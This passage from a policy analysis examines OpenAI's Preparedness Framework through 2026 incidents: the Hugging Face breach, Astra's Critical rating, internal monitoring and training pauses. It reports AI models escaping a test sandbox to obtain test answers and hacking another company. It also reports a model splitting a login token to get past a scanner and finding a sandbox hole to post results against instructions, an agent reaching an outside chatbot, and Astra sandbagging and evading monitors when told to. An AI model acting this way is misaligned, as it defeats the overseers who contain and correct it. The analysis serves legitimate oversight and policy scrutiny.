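Gallagher criticised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for a similar arrangement, in which a minimal compliance document satisfies SB 53 while the detailed safety policy stays voluntary. OpenAI justifies its own arrangement by saying that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. This argument has some merit, because a company might write fewer strict rules if every lapse could bring a penalty. But it also means the state is least able to enforce the strictest rules on internal use.

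### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. According to a second Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

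When it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that the model did not cross the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

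Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria for Critical. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it planned to have Critical-standard safeguards before going further. Johnston thought the model met the threshold on a plain reading, because it had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

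Johnston also pointed out a weakness in the argument, which is that the flaws the models exploited may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Two companies' systems are also not obviously "many". The criterion based on a new strategy fits the breach better because it does not require flaws of every severity. It still requires that the targets were well defended and the strategy was new, which outsiders could hardly judge before OpenAI published its technical account.

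Version 2 also gives the critics some support. OpenAI's explanation of the Critical level includes the hacking of its own infrastructure as an example of how a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI also commits to judging thresholds on all the available evidence, so a real attack could outweigh a reassuring benchmark result. If OpenAI had been as cautious with the unreleased model as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it would have treated the model as Critical and halted further development unless it could rule that level out.

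OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was reviewing it with external advisers, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. The spokesperson said OpenAI would publish a technical report after the review.

Johnston also revived the February complaint. OpenAI had argued then that its model lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston said the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly" had it, and asked where the safeguards were. His point about autonomy was well supported, since the models reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's own condition. OpenAI had found no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.5, only one model generation earlier, so either capabilities had risen very quickly or the proxy tests were poor predictors.

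### Does testing count as deployment?

OpenAI could still argue that the misalignment rule did not cover the breach, because the rule concerns large-scale internal deployment and the models were being tested. Version 2 does not define deployment, but the order of its steps supports this argument. Every covered model goes through capability tests "prior to deployment", and OpenAI calls the model it tests a "deployment candidate", so running those tests can hardly be a deployment in itself. Calvin described the unreleased model as "internally deployed", which would be right if OpenAI's staff were also using it for their work. GPT-5.6 Sol was deployed externally, but external deployment triggers the misuse safeguards. Whether OpenAI also had to guard against misalignment would again depend on how its staff were using the model.

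Some of the framework's requirements do apply during testing. OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops a High-capability model, including isolating workloads, limiting access and watching security logs around the clock. The escape was arguably a failure of such controls, although OpenAI designed them mainly to keep intruders out. The duties for a Critical model would also apply, because they begin during development.

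This leaves a High model with the least protection against misalignment during testing, when it may be especially dangerous. OpenAI's test procedure calls for the most powerful settings and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The rating that would require stronger safeguards often comes from those same tests, so OpenAI takes the risk before it has the rating. Limiting the rule to "large-scale" use also looks mistaken after July, when two models in a single evaluation caused a breach at another company.

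Extending the rule to tests would help only if the safeguards worked. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

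## What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical: Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical cybersecurity capability, its highest threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. At the time, OpenAI was still tightening its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had played no part.

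OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and let the others continue. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every agentic use of Astra, including training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) and can call in staff to interrupt it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra's release.

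OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then cleared workloads to resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

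OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI reported that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

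### Whether version 2 required a full halt

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Taken literally, this meant stopping all development of Astra, including the training that already met the new security requirements.

Section 4.4 also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and under the precautionary practice OpenAI had followed with GPT-5.3-Codex, Astra counted as Critical from 7 August. OpenAI could still answer that the clause did not apply until it rated the model on 1 September. Version 2 gives this some support, because OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards for a system that "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

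The lenient reading relies on sections 4.2 and 4.4, which require safeguards during development and do not mention a halt. On this reading, OpenAI halts development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and in August it was supplying them. A good practical argument for this reading is that training a model to refuse harmful requests or stay within security limits is itself further development, so a total halt would have stopped some of the work that made Astra safer. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment workloads when moving work to the new environments.

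The wording allows an even more lenient reading because the halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, even if it has not built them. OpenAI had a list of requirements on 7 August. If that list counts as the Critical standard, the halt could have ended within a day. The clause would then restrict very little, because a company could end any halt by writing down what it already planned to do.

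A passage in OpenAI's 1 September post comes closest to a public standard for Critical models. In it, OpenAI calls for safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks with Astra, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI set no measurable levels for either. It published the passage together with its judgement that Astra was safe enough to release, so outsiders could not tell in August what standard the continuing development had to meet. OpenAI made no equivalent public finding about that development.

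The literal reading fits the wording better. The table calls for a halt, and OpenAI slowed down. This departure is easy to defend for safety training and the tests needed to settle the rating, but harder to defend for the large run, which seems to have been one of those OpenAI had held back for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted that run after adding new safety and security requirements, but has not said that those requirements are the Critical standard.

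The two-week training pause is also weak evidence that OpenAI complied with the clause. According to the 1 September post, it came after the Hugging Face breach, so it may have ended before OpenAI had any concern about Astra's rating. The 7 August pause, though, went beyond what the clause requires in one respect. It covered "internal activities" of any kind, which would include employees' use of the model, while the clause mentions only development.

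Axios adopted the lenient reading without arguing for it, writing that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The literal reading seems to have had no prominent advocate in August. Nathan Calvin of Encode had come closest in July, when he asked about the unreleased model behind the breach. Critics may have been quiet because OpenAI had at least slowed down. Axios wrote that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns, and noted that in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause training.

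### Protection inside the company and at release

With Astra, OpenAI strengthened protection inside the company first.

The main addition was monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

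Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor all training and other runs that used tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had extended the requirement on 7 August to every use of Astra with tools.

For the public release, OpenAI added protection against misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a model that refuses more. OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first and planned to widen access for defenders later. It also extended misalignment monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, through a system that "parallels our internal setup", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*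 (2026).

OpenAI said that retrospective tests led it to believe the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If that is right, OpenAI's public models had better safeguards than the ones it was testing internally.

Astra's alignment results were encouraging. In a simulation based on the breach, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

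But Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI's internal monitors depend partly on the chain of thought, so the company was relying on a safeguard that was weaker for its newest model.

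### The evaluation before internal use

The safety overview of 3 September also mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" but does not explain it. The phrase presumably means that employees cannot start using a model for ordinary work until it has passed a set of alignment tests.

OpenAI described such a process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

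During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model outside this containment, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

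Before that step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. Employees using Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, which checks potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, especially for attempts to take data out of the company.

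The practice described in the article is stricter than version 2's rules for internal use at High, because it applies protections against both misuse and misalignment to frontier models generally. But the article doesn't mention a passing threshold for the alignment tests, and it says only that SAG may review decisions at each stage, whereas version 2 makes that review standard for covered deployments. OpenAI can also revise a description of its current practice more easily than it can revise the framework.

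### What prompted the pauses

In August, the Critical threshold led OpenAI to monitor all of Astra's use with tools and to apply its strictest security level. Several of OpenAI's other pauses in 2026 had little visible connection to the framework.

The earliest involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when some employees used the model. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for submitting them to a public GitHub page. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token to access other systems' private solutions. The model split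 the token into pieces and reassembled them later, writing in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted such behaviour. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that could pause a session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post.

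Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and its candour, but objected to the decision to put the model back to work. He argued that OpenAI had become better at catching the model's attempts without removing its motive for making them, and that this approach would soon fail as models improved. He also doubted that the model had simply forgotten its instructions. The token incident supports him, because the model knew it was evading a control. The GitHub incident is less clear, because the model had received conflicting instructions.

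The post does not mention the Preparedness Framework, although version 2 covers significant agents deployed only internally. The framework's rule on misalignment safeguards is for "large-scale" deployment, so it may not have applied to a use that OpenAI described as limited. If so, some of OpenAI's best evidence of misbehaviour during internal use came from a deployment that its main rule on such misbehaviour did not cover.

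Another pause followed Astra's release. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured internet naming service to send questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. If this was a highest-priority alert, that was much slower than the 30-minute rule allows. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

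These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to interrupt valuable work when something went wrong. They also suggest that incidents influenced when it stopped more than capability ratings did. In August the framework gave OpenAI a reason to act and a name for the danger, but OpenAI worked out most of the requirements as it went along. None of OpenAI's four posts on Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentions SAG or a Safeguards Report, so they do not show how far it followed the framework's decision procedure.

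### The preparedness team

While OpenAI was handling Astra, it also faced a dispute over whether it still had a preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web, Constantin's outlet, that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

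The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to Constantin, nobody disputes that OpenAI assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. In the original article, Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view, and OpenAI responds that one executive does.

OpenAI probably did not break version 2 of the framework even if the Financial Times was right, because that version, unlike the beta, does not assign duties to the Preparedness team by name. The reorganisation could still have made the rules harder to apply, since it came about a week before the tests that raised concerns about Astra. There is no public evidence that it affected those tests.

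### The promised revision

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before rating Astra Critical but did not. It had not firmly promised to do so, but without the update it had no published Critical standard when it needed one.

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, however, reported that a rewrite was already under way.

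On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a requirement would apply whether or not the model had reached Critical, and so would avoid much of the argument over when Astra reached it. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. It did not make clear whether that would be the next version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

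OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The latest posts on its safety news page in early November included one on its system for stopping research workloads and one on a cybersecurity model, but no revised framework.
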